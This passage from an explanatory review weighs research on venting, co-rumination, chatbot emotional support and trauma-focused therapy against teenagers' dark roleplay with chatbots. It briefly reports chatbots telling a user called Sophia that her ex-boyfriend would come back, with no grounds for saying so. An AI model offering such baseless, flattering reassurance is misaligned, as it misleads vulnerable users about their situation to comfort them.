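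These results seem to favour relief, and they resemble the finding that venting with an AI reduced young adults' negative affect more when arousal was medium to high. But every pupil in both experiments gave out blasts, so there was no comparison group that simply waited. The pupils could have felt better without any aggression, because the provocation had stopped and they had moved on to a game in which they couldn't get hurt. The similar fall in both groups of the second experiment is also hard to reconcile with the hydraulic model, since louder blasts should have released more pressure.

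Lin and colleagues also describe an experiment on social exclusion, which is closer to what happens at a school lunch table. Participants who had been excluded reported more positive emotion after attacking a voodoo doll representing a person. Like a chatbot character, a doll can't be hurt. In the Hunan experiments, by contrast, the researchers wanted pupils to believe they were punishing a real child, and removed anyone who guessed that the opponent was a computer or an AI.

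All these emotion ratings came immediately after the aggression, too early to favour either hypothesis about dark roleplay.

### Writing an insult down and throwing it away

Writing down angry thoughts and throwing the page away may reduce anger more than hitting something does. In *Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper* (Kanaya and Kawai, 2024), adults in Japan wrote a short essay and received an insulting assessment of it. They then spent three minutes writing down what they thought about the insult and why they felt as they did. Half threw the page into a bin, and half kept it in a plastic folder on the desk.

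Among the 50 people in this experiment, average anger in the disposal group rose from 1.6 to 3.3 on a six-point scale after the insult, then fell to 1.9 after disposal. In the group that kept the page, it rose from 1.8 to 3.5 and fell only to 2.6. In a second experiment with 46 people, one group put the page in a shredder and the other put it in a clear box, so both used a container on the desk. The shredder group ended about 0.8 points less angry. That is a large effect by the usual convention, and it suggests that the meaning of getting rid of the page matters more than the act of throwing it.

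The finding is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Kanaya and Kawai also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. They treat a value above 3 as support for an effect, but the values for the difference between the groups' changes in anger were 1.17 and 1.62. General negative affect didn't differ between the groups. Participants may also have guessed that throwing the page away was supposed to help and rated their anger lower because of it.

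Discharge is also a doubtful explanation, because both groups wrote down the same kind of thoughts. If the effect is real, it came from treating the matter as finished. A teenager who deletes a chat after a furious scene may get a similar benefit, but Kanaya and Kawai didn't test disposal on a screen. Saving the chat and continuing it the next day is more like keeping the page.

### From a punching bag to a chatbot

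Bushman's experiment suggests that the effect of angry roleplay depends on whom the player has in mind. A teenager who punches a mafia boss in a roleplay may be like the students who thought about fitness while hitting the bag, because she isn't thinking about whoever upset her. The boy who named his character after his friend is more like the students who looked at the critic's photograph. On this evidence, his scene should leave him somewhat angrier than a puzzle game would, while hers should make little difference. Nobody has tested either prediction with a chatbot.

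Typing takes less physical effort than boxing, so arousal should matter less in roleplay. But the 20-minute writing experiment suggests that priming and rumination don't depend on physical effort, and a scene can last far longer than two minutes at a punching bag. A chatbot's replies could also provoke the user. Bushman notes that a new provocation can produce more anger in someone already worked up from physical activity, because the person mistakes the existing arousal for anger at the provocation. If an angry scene raised arousal in the same way, a character who sneered after the first punch could make the boy angrier than a punching bag would.

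The provocations also differ. A stranger's rude comment about an essay has no consequences after the experiment, so anger fades if the student sits quietly. A teenager who is angry at friends she has to see every day may spend those quiet minutes going over what they did, so a roleplay scene that merely distracted her might leave her less angry than sitting quietly would. Laboratory studies with control groups that sit quietly may therefore make acting out look worse than it is for her. But they also can't detect harm that builds up over weeks of replaying the same quarrel.

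Age is a smaller obstacle, because the pooled analysis found no detectable relation between the average age of a study's participants and the effect of arousing activities, although the average across studies was 24. The Hunan pupils felt better immediately after aggression, but that study had no control group, so it can't show that adolescents respond differently from Bushman's students.

Sadness usually involves low arousal and doesn't come with an urge to attack, so much of the case against venting anger doesn't obviously apply to someone who wants to cry at a tragic story. Judging by Kanaya and Kawai's results, what works for anger may do nothing for other bad feelings.

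The girl in the lunch-table scene doesn't act out anger. She stands with her tray while her friends reject her again. None of these experiments put participants through the insult a second time, so the punching-bag results apply to her only weakly. They would be a closer match if she had thrown the tray at her friends. Rumination is still a risk in her scene, because it can prolong sadness as well as anger, and people often ruminate with others.

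## Talking through distress with a friend or a chatbot

Suppose the girl from the lunch table rings a friend from another class that evening. The friend wants to hear everything, so the two of them go over what "a lot" might have meant, wonder what the other three say when she isn't there, and agree that the rest of term will probably be awful. After an hour she feels closer to her friend than she has in weeks, but she also has more to worry about.

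This is co-rumination, or rumination in conversation with another person. Amanda Rose, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, introduced the term in 2002 to explain an apparent contradiction. Confiding in friends makes friendships closer, and close friendships are thought to protect people from depression. But girls confide in their friends more than boys do, and from adolescence onwards they also have more depression and anxiety.

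### Closer and more distressed

Rose gave questionnaires to 608 pupils aged about 8 to 15. To measure co-rumination, she asked them to rate 27 statements from "not at all true" to "really true". One statement was that their friend always tried to get every detail out of them when they had a problem. Pupils who scored higher had closer friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls scored higher than boys, which partly accounted for both their closer friendships and their greater distress.

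The two effects seem to come from different parts of the conversation. *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships* (Calmes and Roberts, 2008) reports Rose's finding that co-rumination's overlap with solitary rumination accounted for its link with distress, while its overlap with self-disclosure, or telling someone personal things, accounted for its link with closeness. On this view, the phone call helps the girl because she told someone what happened, and may harm her because the two of them kept going over it.

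Rose surveyed her pupils only once, so their distress could have caused the talking. In 2007, Rose, Wendy Carlson and Erika Waller followed 813 pupils of similar ages for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start later had closer friendships and more symptoms of depression and anxiety, after allowing for their earlier levels. Girls who started with more distress or closer friendships also went on to co-ruminate more. Among boys, co-rumination predicted closer friendships but not more symptoms.

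For girls, this looks much like what the entrenchment hypothesis predicts. The call leaves the girl with more distress to discuss and a closer friend to discuss it with, so she is more likely to ring again. The calls also feel useful, so she has little reason to suspect that they add to her distress. *It takes two to co-ruminate* (2025) recorded 85 pairs of close friends, mostly female students, discussing a problem for eight minutes. The friends then watched the recording and rated how much they had been dwelling on the problem in each half-minute. The more both friends got stuck dwelling on it, the more responsive they found each other and the more they thought the problem had been solved.

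### How large the cost is

Later research suggests that the link between co-rumination and depressive symptoms is weak on average. *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms* (Dong, Qi and Zhao, 2025) pooled 66 studies of 27,794 children, adolescents and young adults. It found a correlation of 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so co-rumination statistically accounts for less than 2% of the variation in symptoms. The link was weaker in adolescents than in older groups, and it didn't differ reliably between males and females, although the 2007 results had suggested it might.

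Some of the link may also come from how depressed people describe their friendships. A teenager who feels hopeless may remember a conversation as gloomier than it was. The correlation tended to be higher in studies that used Rose's original questionnaire than in those that used other versions or coded the conversations themselves, though the difference was only marginally significant.

Studies that follow the same people over time can control for lasting differences between them. *Modeling Heterogeneity in the Simultaneous Emotional Costs and Social Benefits of Co-Rumination* (2021) drew on seven surveys of 1,504 adolescents over four years. When adolescents co-ruminated more than they usually did, they also tended to report more anxiety, depressive symptoms and closeness. But this average pattern varied widely, and some adolescents had only the rise in symptoms or only the rise in closeness.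 Those whose symptoms rose most gained less closeness than others did.

*More benefits than costs* (2025) surveyed 510 Dutch adolescents four times. Those who generally co-ruminated more had more depressive symptoms than others. But when adolescents co-ruminated more than usual, they had better friendships and no more depressive symptoms than usual. Co-rumination also didn't predict later changes in either. This is the strongest challenge to the 2007 findings. The sample was a third the size of the 2021 one, so the study may have missed a small effect. But the 2021 result can't show whether co-rumination or depressive symptoms came first. A teenager whose friends have just dropped her will have more to talk about and more to be sad about, even if the talking does no harm.

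The clearest lesson for a distressed teenager may be the difference between talking about problems and dwelling on them. In *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks*, Malamut and Andrews (2026) asked 579 Finnish pupils, with an average age of 14, which classmates they talked to about problems or feelings. The pupils then rated four statements about each classmate they named, such as that the pair kept talking about a problem even after both knew all the details.

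Pupils who named more classmates they confided in had slightly fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression, even after the researchers accounted for how many friends each pupil had. Among pupils who named at least one classmate, those who dwelt on problems more had more symptoms, but also closer and more satisfying friendships. Neither pattern differed between girls and boys. The study compared pupils at the same point in time, so it can't show that confiding in more people protects anyone. The link with fewer symptoms was also less consistent when the researchers repeated the survey a few weeks later. Still, the study suggests that adolescents who tell nobody about a problem aren't necessarily better off than those who talk about it too much.

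There is also some evidence that dwelling on problems together, or co-rumination, can help socially anxious teenagers. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, a study of early adolescents, found that social anxiety was less strongly associated with depressive symptoms among those who co-ruminated more. Socially anxious teenagers may also be the most tempted to confide in a chatbot instead.

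A friend can also be affected by what she hears. *Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships* followed 274 pairs of friends over six months and found that depressive symptoms spread between them. Co-rumination helped explain the spread, but ordinary self-disclosure did not. A chatbot doesn't become depressed or bring its own problems to later conversations, which removes one way distress can grow between friends. However, it can still prompt an adolescent to go over every detail of a problem.

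Researchers also can't assume that co-rumination has the same effects with every partner. Calmes and Roberts surveyed 345 college students and found that co-rumination with a closest friend helped explain why women had more depressive symptoms and more satisfying friendships than men. Co-rumination with parents, roommates and romantic partners mostly didn't explain such differences. Since the findings varied among human partners, they may well be different for chatbots too.

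### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Experiments on venting to chatbots resemble roleplay more closely in one respect, because the user types alone and a language model replies. In *AI as your ally*, Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) had 150 undergraduates in Singapore vent in two ways, a week apart and in varying order. *When No One's Around to Listen*, a summary by Singapore Management University, where Hu was a doctoral student, describes the procedure. Students recalled a frustrating experience with another person. In one session they discussed it for ten minutes with My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, and in the other they typed their reflections into a Word document.

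Anger, frustration and fear fell more with the chatbot than with the document. Sadness and stress didn't differ significantly between the two, and the chatbot didn't make students feel less lonely or better supported. The earlier finding about venting and arousal comes from this research. It concerns which feelings fell more, so it doesn't mean that the chatbot helped agitated students more than calm ones.

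Hu and her co-authors think immediate, personal replies made the students feel heard. But the document may also have been easy to improve on. Writing about one's own emotions can prolong anger, as the 1998 experiment on unfair treatment suggests, and expressive writing can lower mood at first even when it helps later. If typing into Word kept some students angry, the chatbot could have looked helpful merely by interrupting them. A third session with a puzzle game would have shown how much the students' anger faded without venting.

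A second experiment tested whether it matters who seems to be replying. In *Emotional support through AI*, Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 279 people to vent to a chatbot or to a partner presented as human. An AI wrote the replies in both cases, with slight edits to make the supposed human more convincing. Stress and loneliness fell and perceived support rose by similar amounts in the two groups.

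The 2026 improvements were changes from before the conversation to after it, and people might have become less stressed in that time without talking to anyone. The 2025 experiment compared venting to a chatbot with writing in a document, and found no advantage for the chatbot in stress, loneliness or support. The two findings are compatible if stress falls after both activities.

Similar results in the two groups also don't prove that the label makes no difference. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment would have missed a true effect size of 0.2 about half the time or more. There may also be opposing effects, since some people may value a human's reply more but find it easier to be honest with a chatbot. That could be especially true of a teenager who is ashamed of having no one to sit with. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found in experiments that people feared judgment less after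 receiving support from an AI than from a human, and that this improved their well-being.

Neither Hu experiment tested adolescents, included a group that didn't vent, or followed up with participants days or weeks later. Together they provide some evidence that venting to a chatbot brings relief, but almost none about recovery.

### Validation and a new view

A sympathetic reply can offer validation, which means recognising someone's feeling and telling them it makes sense, or reappraisal, which means changing the feeling by changing how they see the situation. If the girl's friend says, "That was a horrible thing to do to you," she is validating the hurt. If she says that the one with the bag has been scared of losing her own place since September, she is offering a reappraisal. PsyPost's *Talking with a virtual human might help to reduce negative emotions* (2022) similarly distinguishes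 emotional support, which offers comfort and closeness, from cognitive support, which aims at longer-term healing by changing how someone thinks.

In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih tested the two in combination. They asked 1,208 employed American adults, with an average age of 38, to describe something at work that had made them angry. The participants then exchanged five rounds of messages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and could continue for as long as they liked. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert called Emily Carter, who had a fake LinkedIn profile.

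In all four groups, the model had instructions to help the person see the event differently. In one example from those instructions, someone worries because a classmate sneers when they enter the room. The suggested reply is that this may be a coincidence, and that if the classmate really is sneering, an unkind person doesn't deserve their attention. In two of the groups, the model also had to name the person's emotion, affirm it and claim to share it.

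Average anger fell from 5.3 to 4.1 on a seven-point scale. The fall was larger with validation, and larger when people thought they were talking to a human:

| Who the person thought was replying | Reappraisal only | Reappraisal with validation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | −0.92 | −1.18 |
| A human expert | −1.24 | −1.49 |

For people who knew they were talking to an AI, validation added about a quarter of a point (an effect size of roughly 0.18). The human label had a slightly larger effect, about 0.22, but the 2026 Hu experiment could have missed an effect that small. The 0.22 estimate may also be a little inflated, because Li and Shih removed 87 people who didn't believe that Emily Carter was human and had no matching group to remove from the AI conditions.

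The experiment shows that validation can make reappraisal work slightly better. It can't show whether validation works by itself, because every group received reappraisal. It also can't show how much either one helped, because no group simply waited or talked about something else. Describing an incident in at least 80 words probably brought back some anger, which may have been fading anyway. Like the Hu experiments, the experiment measured only immediate effects.

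Other evidence suggests that sympathy may add even less. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* describes research in which adding or removing validation did not change how helpful a message was. Practical suggestions, such as a breathing technique, mattered most. The AI messages outperformed human ones for anger and fear but only matched them for sadness, a pattern similar to the Singapore result. Perhaps a quick suggestion can ease anger and fear, but even a good message can't solve the problem of someone who is grieving or lonely.

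Validation without reappraisal starts to look like co-rumination. The model had instructions to match the intensity of the person's feelings, and the sample replies Li and Shih gave it included "Seeing you so disappointed is really bringing me down too". An hour of such replies alone would be much like the phone call between the girl and her friend. Validation also made people feel more attached to the AI, much as co-rumination brings friends closer.

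### Why venting seems to help in one study and not in another

Bushman's punching-bag experiment and the Singapore experiment with My AI were designed to answer different questions, though the first seems to be evidence against venting and the second evidence for it.

| Research | What people did | Compared with | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punching-bag experiment | Hit a bag while thinking of a critic | Sitting quietly | Minutes later | Slightly more anger |
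| Hu and colleagues (2025) | Vented to a general chatbot | Writing alone | After the session | Less anger and fear, no clear difference in sadness |
| Li and Shih | Discussed anger with an AI that offered reappraisal and validation | Reappraisal without validation | After the chat | A slightly larger fall in anger |
| Rose and colleagues (2007) | Dwelt on problems with a friend | Pupils who did so less | Six months later | Closer friendships, and more symptoms in girls |

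Differences in comparison groups could explain much of the disagreement. If anger fades when people sit quietly but not when they write about its cause, talking to a chatbot could reduce anger more than writing does but no more than sitting quietly. Nobody has compared chatbots, writing and sitting quietly in the same study.

The chatbot's response probably matters too. My AI is a general-purpose assistant, and such chatbots often respond to a complaint with sympathy, then advice or another way to see it. A punching bag offers no new way to see an insult. The students came to vent, but some may have reappraised what upset them. If so, the experiment tested something closer to Li and Shih's conversations than to venting alone.

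The rest of the apparent conflict arises because the chatbot experiments measured relief after one conversation, whereas the research on friends concerns a habit. McLaughlin, Aldao and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,065 early adolescents three times over seven months and found that those who ruminated more became more aggressive. A boy who complains to a chatbot about his friend could feel calmer after each conversation but grow angrier over several months if the conversations keep bringing him back to the same messages. But he might have brooded more without the chatbot, and researchers are only beginning to understand the long-term effects of heavy chatbot use.

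### What kind of responder a character is

The chatbots in these experiments replied to users about events in the users' own lives. In dark roleplay, one character replies to another, and the story may have no character whose role is to help.

The three friends at the lunch table are an extreme case. When the girl asks what she did wrong, they don't recognise her hurt, and the only new view they offer is that she is "kind of a lot", which confirms her fear. Their reply is closer to a second insult than to anything My AI was likely to say. The venting experiments are therefore no reason to expect the scene to relieve her distress, even if the same language model produces both conversations.

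Other characters are more like a co-ruminating friend. If the traumatised soldier from the Discord server tells the user's character that he hates himself, and her character replies that she hates herself too, they can go on like this for hours. They may never discuss the user's own life, but if the user has projected her problems onto her character, the scene could have most of what Malamut and Andrews asked about: a long conversation that covers details both sides already know, bad things that might happen, and how upset everyone is.

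It might also lack the main benefit of co-rumination. A girl who dwells on her problems with a friend may at least grow closer to that friend, who may sit with her at lunch the next day. The soldier can't sit with her, and though she might feel attached to him, that isn't the same benefit.

A character can offer validation or a new perspective without leaving the story. One of the three friends could catch up with the girl after lunch, say that what they did was cruel, and admit that she went along with it because she was afraid of being next. The apology is invented, but the idea that people sometimes exclude others out of fear could still help the girl, although she might not believe it from a character she had built herself.

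A new view can also be wrong. Chatbots gave Quentin's friend Sophia a more comforting view of her break-up by telling her that her boyfriend would come back, but they had no grounds for saying so. Li and Shih suggested in their instructions that an annoying colleague might have personal problems and need support. That is reasonable advice, but it could give a teenager whose friends are bullying her a reason to keep spending time with them.

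The girl can also change how the other character responds during a scene, because the model continues what she writes. If she types that the friend with the bag looks ashamed, the model may continue with an apology. She therefore has more control over the reply than she would have over a real friend's, but she may have to imagine a different view of what happened before the model gives her one.

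## Retelling trauma in treatment

Some therapists treat post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) by asking patients to go over the worst thing that ever happened to them, in detail, many times, which looks a lot like rumination. People with PTSD keep reliving a terrible event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge long after the danger has passed. *Cognitive behavioural therapies with a trauma focus for children and adolescents* (Lambert, Doherty and Harrison, 2025) reports that about one in six young people who go through a trauma develop PTSD. Half of those recover within six months without treatment, but few do after that.

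Exposure therapy differs from rumination mainly in what the person goes over. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) describes people with PTSD who push away the worst moments of the event but dwell on why it happened to them, how they could have prevented it or how they might take revenge. Someone can therefore think about an event all day and still avoid remembering its worst moments. In exposure, a therapist helps the person face the avoided memory repeatedly until it is less frightening.

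### How exposure works

Suppose a group of older boys beat up a 15-year-old on a night bus a year ago. He has nightmares, won't take buses and changes the subject when anyone mentions that night. His therapist uses prolonged exposure, a treatment that the psychologist Edna Foa developed.

The therapist first checks that the patient has PTSD, is safe now and wants to be treated. In the next session or two, the therapist explains why the treatment might help: avoiding the memory brings relief each time but leaves the memory as frightening as before. *Prolonged exposure therapy for PTSD in sexually abused adolescents* (Perrin, 2013) says that adults need no more preparation than this.

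Then the boy closes his eyes and describes the attack aloud, in the present tense and in as much detail as he can. When he reaches the end, he starts again, and he may go on for half an hour or more. The therapist occasionally asks him to rate his distress from 0 to 100. She slows him down when he gets to the first blow, which he would rather skip. Afterwards they discuss what he noticed. He has blamed himself for a year for not getting off the bus, and he doesn't remember until the fourth telling that the doors were shut.

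Between sessions he listens to a recording of his own account and works up to riding a bus again, first by day and with a friend. Perrin notes that patients do this kind of homework only after the therapist has led them through exposure in person.

One explanation for why this works is that fear fades with repetition. The boy might rate his distress at 80 during the first telling, 60 by the third and 30 a few weeks later. His fear had not faded earlier because he always turned away while it was still high.

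Another explanation is that he learns to expect something different. He thought that if he let himself remember, he would break down and be unable to stop. When he does remember, that doesn't happen. The old expectation is still there, but a new one now competes with it. If this explanation is right, his fear needn't fall during the session, as long as what he dreaded doesn't happen. There is some support for this, since how much fear falls within a session has generally been a poor predictor of who recovers.

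Both explanations may be partly right. CEBC, a Californian clearinghouse for child welfare programmes, includes both in its description of prolonged exposure for adolescents: distress at reminders falls over time, and patients learn that they can tolerate it.

They have different implications for the girl at the lunch table, though. If fear simply fades with repetition, replaying the rejection fifty times might eventually make it hurt less. If recovery depends on new expectations, a scene in which her friends always turn her away mostly matches what she already expected. She might still learn that she can bear to think about the rejection, but she may never have avoided the memory. Exposure helps people learn that a past danger is over, whereas she will face the same three friends at the same table tomorrow.

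### Trials with adolescents

Therapists were slow to use prolonged exposure with teenagers. They feared it would worsen symptoms in patients who hadn't yet learned coping skills, according to a news release from Penn Medicine, the medical centre where Foa worked.

Foa and colleagues tested this in *Prolonged exposure vs supportive counseling for sexual abuse-related PTSD in adolescent girls* (2013). They randomly assigned 61 girls aged 13 to 18 to prolonged exposure (31) or supportive counselling (30). Each girl could have up to 14 sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. The counsellors had never used exposure before, and received a four-day workshop and supervision every two weeks. The symptom scores below come from MDedge's *Exposure therapy trumped supportive counseling for adolescent PTSD*, and the recovery rates come from Perrin.

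| | Prolonged exposure | Supportive counselling |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD symptoms before treatment (0 to 51) | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| PTSD symptoms after treatment | 6.7 | 16.1 |
| No longer had PTSD | 83% | 54% |
| Completed treatment | 28 of 31 | 25 of 30 |

MDedge also reports that 24 girls in the exposure group and 13 in the comparison group no longer had PTSD. These come to 77% and 43%, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large either way. A year later, the girls who had received exposure still scored 6 points better on the symptom scale and were less depressed. These results show recovery as well as relief, and the fear that exposure would drive girls away or make them worse looks mistaken.

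The counsellors in the comparison group listened with empathy, encouraged the girls to talk about their feelings and told them they could cope. They also offered them the chance to talk about the abuse, but none of the girls described it. The trial therefore suggests that validation helps more when combined with structured retelling. Retelling may not account for all of the added benefit, because girls in the exposure group also had homework and practice with everyday reminders. Symptoms fell by 13 points even in the counselling group, though some of that may have been natural recovery.

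The researchers also excluded girls who were actively suicidal or had certain other serious conditions, whereas nobody screens teenagers this way before they use a roleplay app.

Rossouw, Yadin and colleagues (2018) reported a second trial in *Prolonged exposure therapy and supportive counselling for posttraumatic stress disorder in adolescents*. They planned to have nurses in South Africa treat 90 adolescents, but the trial ended up with 63, according to a later review, *Clinical Efficacy of Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*. Exposure again reduced symptoms more than supportive counselling did, and it was still more effective at six months.

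### How much depends on the retelling

Prolonged exposure is one form of trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy. In other forms, patients retell the trauma later, after learning to name their feelings, cope with them and question their thoughts. Perrin reports that 79% of sexually abused 8- to 14-year-olds recovered in a trial of one such form, close to the rate in Foa's trial.

Hoppen, Wessarges and colleagues, in *Psychological Interventions for Child and Adolescent PTSD*, pooled 70 randomised trials with 5,528 participants. In samples with an average age of 12 or more, trauma-focused therapy had an effect size of 1.09 compared with no treatment or a waiting list. The effect size was 0.53 compared with active alternatives such as usual care, so about half of the apparent benefit disappears when the other group also gets some help.

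Therapies that did not focus on the trauma did almost as well. Across all ages, trauma-focused therapy was ahead by only 0.19, which could be due to chance, although the gap was 0.35 in trials where parents took part. The small overall difference is the main reason to doubt that retelling is essential.

The most recent analysis gives retelling a larger role. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dismantling Psychological Interventions for Youth with Complex Trauma*, reviewed 48 trials of 6,017 children and adolescents who had been through war, abuse, the death of a parent or other severe adversity. Treatment reduced PTSD symptoms by 0.65 standard deviations compared with control groups. More than six months later, the difference was 0.44 standard deviations. About 8% of participants dropped out.

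Li and colleagues then estimated how much each part of treatment contributed by comparing treatments that included it with treatments that didn't. The method assumes that each part adds a fixed amount, whatever it is combined with. Exposure was the only part with a clear effect by itself (0.85), but the plausible range was wide, from 0.06 to 1.60. When they left out trials with a high risk of bias, no single part had a clear effect.

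The benefit can also take time to appear. *A scoping review investigating the use of exposure* describes a trial with 85 former child soldiers in Uganda. Some received narrative exposure therapy, in which patients tell their life story in order, describing the traumas in detail. Others took a course to catch up on schoolwork, and the rest waited. The therapy had done no better than the course after three months, but it was ahead by 0.41 after a year.

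Most of these treatments involved a therapist or another trained person. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, a general review, cites a pooled analysis of internet and mobile programmes for young people with post-traumatic symptoms, which found no difference from control groups. For a teenager, using one of these programmes is in some ways more like being alone with a chatbot than like the treatment girls received in Foa's trial, although the programmes didn't involve roleplay.

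### Writing about it alone

Expressive writing is done without a therapist. In 1986, James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall asked students to write for 15 minutes on each of four days, either about a traumatic experience or about something trivial. Students who wrote about both the facts of the trauma and their feelings were in a worse mood straight afterwards, but over the next six months they went to the student health centre less often than students who had written about trivial subjects.

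Later researchers have mostly kept to this format, with less impressive results. *The Utility of Verbal Therapy for Pediatric Cancer Patients and Survivors* describes an early analysis by Joshua Smyth of 13 studies, which found a benefit with an average effect size of 0.47. Smyth also found that writing raised distress at the time, and that the size of this rise was unrelated to the later benefit. *Effectiveness of online expressive writing in reducing psychological distress* notes that the largest analysis found improvements in depression, anxiety and distress, while several others found little or no effect on mental health.

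Expressive writing has a small average benefit for adolescents. In 2015, Travagin, Margola and Revenson pooled 21 studies of 10- to 18-year-olds who weren't in treatment and found an overall effect of 0.13 standard deviations. At that size, about 55% of the writers would do better than the average person in the control group.

It isn't clear why writing helps when it does. *Effectiveness of Expressive Writing in the Reduction of Psychological Distress* lists several possible explanations, including releasing held-back emotions, reorganising one's thoughts and getting used to the memory. The first is close to the catharsis hypothesis, but if releasing emotions were the whole explanation, people should feel better as soon as they finish writing.

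Retelling a trauma in treatment can make people feel worse at first and better later, which is the reverse of the usual pattern with venting. So if a teenager closes a roleplay app in tears, the roleplay hasn't necessarily harmed her. But her tears aren't a sign of progress either, because people can relive a trauma without benefiting from it.

### Debriefing after a trauma

Psychological debriefing spread from the military to civilian life in the 1980s, and some banks and British police forces made it compulsory. It usually consists of a single session of one to three hours in the days after a traumatic event, according to the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Psychological Debriefing for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*. In the standard version, people describe what happened, then their thoughts, then their feelings. The leader tells them that such reactions are normal and helps them plan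 for the future. Debriefing aims to prevent PTSD, partly by letting people express their feelings early.

The review by Rose and colleagues (Suzanna Rose, not the Amanda Rose who studied co-rumination) covered 15 trials of single-session debriefing with people aged 16 and over. It found no sign that debriefing prevented PTSD or reduced depression or anxiety. Six to 13 months later, debriefed people had slightly more severe PTSD symptoms than control groups (standardized mean difference 0.26). In one trial, their odds of having PTSD after a year were two and a half times as high as the control group's. Most of the trials were of poor quality, but the reviewers thought the evidence was strong enough to call for an end to compulsory debriefing.

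*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Hobbs and colleagues, 2000) gives the most detailed account of possible harm. In an Oxford hospital, 106 people who had just been in road accidents received either a one-hour debriefing or none. Three years later, the researchers reached 61 of them. Debriefing had made no difference to post-traumatic symptoms in people who had few at the start. Among those who had many, the people who were not debriefed had recovered, while those who were debriefed still had symptoms.

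That second comparison involved only 17 people, and the eight who had received debriefing also had worse injuries. The difference remained, though less certain, after the researchers adjusted for this. But the debriefing group as a whole also reported more pain after three years. An hour's talk is unlikely to cause lasting pain, so the adjustment may not have fully accounted for differences between the groups. The evidence that debriefing fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

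Debriefing seems to do little for younger people, too. Researchers in Bath tested a debriefing session with 158 survivors of road accidents aged 7 to 18. Eight months later, the debriefing and control groups had both improved considerably, with no significant difference between them.

Mayou and Hobbs's team offered some explanations for the harm but called them speculative. Talking through the accident so early may have interfered with normal recovery. By stressing the value of talking about the experience instead of suppressing it, the researchers may also have encouraged patients to ruminate. Finally, if fear fades with repetition, a single telling may stir up a memory without making it any less frightening.

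O'Neill, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress*, add that people may not have been ready. They don't think the problem is having only one session, and cite an overview in which 20 of 24 reviews reported benefits from single sessions for various mental-health problems. Those sessions often taught a skill such as problem-solving. Adding sessions doesn't solve the problem by itself. Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*, found some benefits from multiple sessions but too little good evidence to recommend them for everyone who goes through a trauma. Many of those people would have recovered anyway.

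### What separates treatment from repetition

The best way to test whether part of a treatment matters is to remove it and see whether patients do worse. Researchers have done this for only some parts of exposure therapy, mostly with adults.

*Depression as a moderator of STAIR Narrative Therapy for women* describes a trial of 104 women with PTSD from childhood abuse. One group learned skills for managing emotions and relationships, then worked through their memories. In the other two groups, supportive counselling replaced either the skills training or the memory work. Women who received both were more likely to recover fully and stay well than women who received no skills training, while those who did no memory work fell in between. In young people, however, Li and colleagues found no clear difference between treatments that begin with such preparation and those that go straight to the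 trauma.

Other trials with adults suggest that exposure can be fairly simple. Prolonged exposure didn't work better for women who had survived assaults when it included formal practice at challenging their beliefs. Retelling the trauma for 20 minutes has also worked about as well as retelling it for 40.

| Ingredient | Have researchers tested it? | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the memory at all | Partly, mostly by comparing whole treatments | Better than supportive counselling in adolescents, but not clearly better than therapies that leave the trauma alone |
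| Learning coping skills first | Yes | Helped women abused as children; no clear advantage in young people |
| Formal practice at challenging beliefs | Yes, in adults | Adding it to exposure made no difference |
| Long retellings | Yes, in adults | Shorter ones worked about as well |
| Choosing people who need treatment | Only indirectly | Debriefing people regardless of need didn't help, but it also differed from exposure in timing and length |
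| Repeating the memory over several sessions | Only indirectly | One session of debriefing didn't help, for reasons that may have nothing to do with repetition |
| Discussion after each retelling | No, mostly assumed | – |
| Practice between sessions | No, mostly assumed | – |
| A trained person who watches and responds | Only indirectly | Internet and mobile programmes did no better than control groups in young people |

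The girl who replays the lunch-table scene every night gets plenty of repetition, but nobody has checked whether she needs to face the memory, explained why it might help or planned what she should do the next day. A therapist might notice that she always stops when the second friend calls her "a lot" and ask what she thinks it means, while the chatbot is more likely to write the friend's next line. These differences are good reasons not to treat the success of exposure therapy as evidence for dark roleplay, though researchers can't say which matters most.

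She can, however, do something that the boy on the bus can't do in prolonged exposure, which is to change what happens.

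## Replaying a scene to change it

Several treatments resemble roleplay with a chatbot more closely than prolonged exposure does, because the patient plays a part in a painful scene and the scene turns out differently. But few trials of these treatments have included teenagers, and a therapist usually decides when and how the scene should change.

### Changing a memory in imagination

Imagery rescripting is a treatment in which a person relives a bad memory in imagination and changes what happens. For example, a 16-year-old boy might keep getting sudden images of a day when he was 12 and his class laughed at him until he cried. In treatment, he closes his eyes and describes the scene as it happened. Then he starts again, but walks into the classroom as his 16-year-old self, who can watch and step in. The therapist asks what the younger boy needs, and the older one tells the class to shut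 up and takes him out into the corridor. Finally, he goes through the scene again as the 12-year-old, with his older self there to help, and can ask for anything else he wants, such as hearing that he did nothing wrong.

He still knows that nobody came to help him that day, but he may change the conclusion he drew from it, for instance that he was pathetic or that nobody would ever take his side.

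Rescripting usually involves some exposure. In *Sleep's role in updating aversive autobiographical memories*, a psychologist used it with healthy volunteers who had upsetting memories, such as being bullied, rejected or falsely accused. The volunteers described the memory in detail before changing anything. If someone improves after such a session, it is hard to tell whether the new ending helped or facing the memory was enough.

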